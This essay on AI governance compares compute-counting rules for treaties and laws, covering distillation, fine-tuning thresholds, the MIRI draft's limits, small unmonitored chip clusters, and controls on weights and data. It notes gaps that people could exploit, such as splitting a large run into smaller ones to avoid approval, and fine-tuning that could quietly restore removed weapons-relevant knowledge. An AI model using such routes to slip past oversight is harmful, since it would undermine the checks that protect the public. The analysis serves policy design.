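New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's, so the June text may not reflect what developers now have to do.

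Both states regulate how developers of the largest models manage and disclose risks, but neither caps training compute. Their threshold is more than a hundred times the compute of the example model. If an H100 costs $4 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its rated speed, that model would cost about $2.5 million to train, so even New York's original distillation clause would not have covered it.

### Ignoring small jobs

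Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the American order to count fine-tuning, but only when it was extensive. They objected that a fully cumulative count would include the training that teaches a model to follow human preferences, which regulators have no reason to discourage. Such a count would also be impractical, because at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

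Their solution is to ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several, and then to count all of it. They derive the figure from the Chinchilla study, which measured how a language model's prediction error falls with more training:

1. The error in that study varies by about 1 percent (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to compute. To be 95 percent sure that a model has improved, an observer therefore needs to see a fall of about 2 percent.
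2. In the scaling law they use, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15.
3. If *C* is the original compute and *C′* is the compute after further training, a 2 percent fall in error requires

*C′* / *C* = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

The model needs 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15 to avoid false alarms.

The large retraining in the example uses 13 percent of the original compute, so this rule would not count it. The model's official total would stay at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, although its developer had used more than 10^24. If the retraining went just past 15 percent, all of it would count and the total would rise to about 1.04 × 10^24.

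The derivation concerns average error on general text and treats fine-tuning as if it were more pretraining. But a model can learn a great deal about one subject while its average error hardly changes. Pistillo and Villalobos cite, in a footnote, a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute. The experiments that restored a missing subject used less than 0.5 percent. The 15 percent rule can identify a developer who is continuing pretraining under another name, but it is little help in detecting when a model has gained competence in a dangerous subject.

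A percentage also allows more fine-tuning for larger models. For Llama 3 405B, 15 percent is 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost six times the MIRI cap. That would have mattered little under the American order, because the model's total compute, including fine-tuning, would have been less than half the 10^26 threshold. A treaty that lets people keep using existing large models would need a fixed limit instead.

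Pistillo and Villalobos also argue that their rule would spare small organisations, since 15 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost over $15 million. That argument is weaker for a low cap, because 15 percent of a 10^24 FLOP run would cost roughly $400,000 at $4 an hour per chip, which many companies and some university laboratories could afford.

### Adding the teacher

Counting only the student's fine-tuning leaves out the compute that the teacher's developer used. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposes counting every computation that could have affected a model, including any used to prepare its data. If another model wrote some of that data, its training counts too, and so does the training of any model that taught it. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the material.

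Under this rule, the student of DeepSeek-V3 would have a total of at least

9 × 10^23 + 1.8 × 10^21 + 1.5 × 10^21 + 3.3 × 10^24 ≈ 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The true total would be higher, because DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from DeepSeek's R1. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow this student, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit it under his way of counting.

This rule is the most complete and probably the hardest to check. Inspectors can estimate the compute of a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but chip records don't show who wrote the training text. To learn that, inspectors would need the data itself and perhaps the teacher model's logs. Much ordinary web text now comes from language models, so a strict reading of the rule would add the compute of every model whose writing ended up in the training data. The EU's exemption for public synthetic data avoids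 that problem but lets some distillation go uncounted.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two simpler rules. One would regulate any student, however small, whose teacher is above the threshold. It would cover a developer who trains a large teacher in secret and sells only the student, but only if someone finds the teacher. The rule would mean some paperwork for small developers if crossing the threshold only triggers reporting, but under a ban it would outlaw every student of DeepSeek-V3, including a harmless customer-service chatbot.

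Their other rule would lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to a factor of ten. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would become 10^23 for any model with a teacher. A short round of fine-tuning would then put the example model far over the limit, while a 7-billion-parameter student at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP would remain legal even if its teacher were the best model in the world. The evidence for a tenfold saving is also thin, and the real saving varies with the student's size and training.

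None of these rules covers retrieval, which involves no training. Pistillo and Villalobos would, however, count unusually heavy compute when a model is run, by adding the training compute it replaces to the model's total. On their estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the normal compute on each answer would count as a model of about 10^26 FLOP. They concede that this would be hard to enforce for the hundreds of smaller models that people could run this way. It would be harder still with open weights, since people may run the model on private machines. Aguirre would limit the speed at which anyone runs an AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, but that is the full rated speed of about 100,000 H100s and would not affect a small group.

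### MIRI's separate limit

The MIRI draft largely avoids these accounting problems by giving post-training its own fixed limits. It would ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP and require approval above 10^22. These limits apply regardless of the original model's size, so they would ban a run of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP even on the 7-billion-parameter model, though a cumulative cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow it.

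| Counting rule, with a cap of 10^24 | Specialist literature | A teacher's answers | Large retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| EU's cumulative count | allowed | allowed | banned |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15 percent rule and teacher rule | allowed | regulated because of the teacher | allowed |
| Aguirre's full count | allowed | banned | banned |
| MIRI's separate limits | allowed without approval | allowed without approval | banned |

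Every rule allows training on the specialist literature. This training takes 9 × 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, so it barely changes the total however it is counted.

For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a developer to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute before starting. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. Only methods on an approved list would be lawful. The agreement's technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training, test them, and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. They could also check whether the data would prepare the model for a dangerous task. Inspectors who read the training data would have a good chance of noticing a large run on weapons-related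 literature.

None of this applies below 10^22 FLOP. The draft's definition of a training run also doesn't specify whether the compute of several runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could divide a job of 10^23 FLOP into a dozen runs, each too small to need approval. Adding Pistillo and Villalobos's phrase "in the aggregate" would make the rule cover such runs, but inspectors would still have to discover that they were parts of the same job.

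### What sixteen chips can do in a month

Limits on training depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are, and the MIRI draft lets people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, they perform

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

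A cluster that no inspector has to visit can therefore exceed the draft's approval threshold within a month. It would need about six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, where the draft bans post-training, and five years to reach the 10^24 cap on training. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their top speed, so the cluster passes 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. They accept that people could secretly exceed the lower limit, and chose the cluster size to make reaching the cap impractical.

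The next table compares these amounts with the compute used in two fine-tuning experiments described earlier. The recovery of the 3-billion-parameter protein model took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the incomplete recovery in *Deep Ignorance* took 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Amount of compute | FLOP | Multiple of the protein model's recovery | Multiple of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
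| MIRI's ban on post-training | 10^23 | about 4,200 | about 7,700 |
| Sixteen H100s for 30 days | 1.6 × 10^22 | about 680 | about 1,300 |
| MIRI's monitoring limit | 10^22 | about 420 | about 770 |
| One H100 for 30 days | 1.0 × 10^21 | about 43 | about 79 |

Sixteen chips could do either job in about an hour or less. Limits that would have stopped R1-Zero therefore can't stop someone from teaching a small model one field's literature.

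The gap may be narrower for large models. If recovery always took about 0.4 percent of pretraining compute, as it did for the larger protein models, restoring a subject to a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft would require approval for that, although a sixteen-chip cluster could still do it undetected in five or six weeks. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the protein models, and it applies only to models whose developers removed the subject, since an ordinary public model may need no recovery.

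### Lowering the limits

Requiring approval for fine-tuning on this scale would mean lowering the monitoring limit about a thousandfold, to around 10^19 FLOP. One H100 reaches that amount in seven hours, and a chip a tenth as fast reaches it in three days. The limit would apply to hospitals adapting a model to medical notes, companies training one on their own manuals, and students and hobbyists. Under the draft's procedure, inspectors from two governments read the data and sign an approval at the site, which could not be carried out for tens of thousands of such jobs.

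Lowering the size limit on unmonitored clusters wouldn't help much either. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight H100s, but even a single chip provides far more compute than small-scale fine-tuning needs. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. They expect a data centre with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

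Challenge inspections, which are made on suspicion, would not fill the gap. The draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country, and the United States and China would both have to agree to each. They could work for a hidden data centre, which needs a building, a power supply and staff who might talk, but inspectors would have much less to find if someone were fine-tuning a model overnight in an office.

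Monitoring personal computers would be even more intrusive. Scher and colleagues consider it because better algorithms might one day make consumer machines dangerous. They doubt it could be done and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". They propose research restrictions partly to avoid having to choose whether to monitor personal computers. Fine-tuning on specialist literature already raises that choice, because one good chip can supply the compute it needs.

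### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the draft can fairly reply that its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues expect to require large amounts of compute. A limit that misses a ten-hour job on one chip can still serve that aim.

Defenders could add that the draft would be useful even if it only slowed misuse. With research restricted and no stronger base models or teachers available, the number of people who can get a given level of help should grow more slowly than it would without an agreement.

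The draft also allows its limits to change. The body's technical staff would test models from approved runs to see what a given amount of compute can achieve, and would watch for new techniques that make old models more capable. If a limit proved too high, the body's director could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. That would help if a new method made runs of 10^21 FLOP dangerous, but it would help less if runs of 10^19 FLOP became dangerous, because lowering the limit doesn't make runs that small any easier to detect.

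The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent for leaving out what inspectors can't see. Scher and colleagues note that it did not cover underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect. The treaty was still worth having, but governments could not treat it as an end to nuclear testing. Presenting a compute cap mainly as protection against biological or chemical weapons would encourage a similar mistake, that of treating the cap as an end to those risks.

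### Weights and data

Governments could add controls on things that matter more than compute for small-scale fine-tuning, such as the release of weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, and that export controls work only if governments apply them at the right points. For the weights themselves, that means acting before publication, because a licence requirement can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

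Khawam opens with a case from June 2026 that shows how much control a company keeps over a model on its own servers. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. This cut off many people who had done nothing wrong, but it took effect, and no government could have switched off a model whose weights had been published in the same way.

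Release controls could also depend on what a model can do. A government might require developers to fine-tune a model as a determined attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and withhold the weights if the fine-tuned model crossed a stated danger level. That could block the release of a capable model trained with only 10^23 FLOP, which a compute cap would allow. The MIRI draft already lets its technical staff test models from approved runs, although mainly to decide whether the limits need changing. Requiring those models to pass a test before publication would be a modest addition.

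Such a rule would require regulators to define the danger level in advance, which OpenAI did not do publicly, and to test for skills that existing benchmarks measure poorly. It would need support from every country whose developers publish strong models, including China. It would also deprive researchers and small companies of some useful models. If a later fine-tuning method worked better than the one used in the test, a model that had passed could become dangerous after release, when nobody could withdraw it.

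In small-scale fine-tuning, a good specialist dataset can cost far more than the compute, so controls on hazardous data address a part of the process that compute limits miss. If governments or journals restricted access to the few most dangerous datasets, they would make both fine-tuning and retrieval less useful.

Data controls work best on material that is new or not yet public. They can't remove papers that thousands of libraries already hold, and overly broad restrictions would slow research on vaccines and treatments. The controls would also have to cover the data used to train widely available models, because distillation can transfer some restricted material from a model trained on it to one whose owner never saw the original documents.
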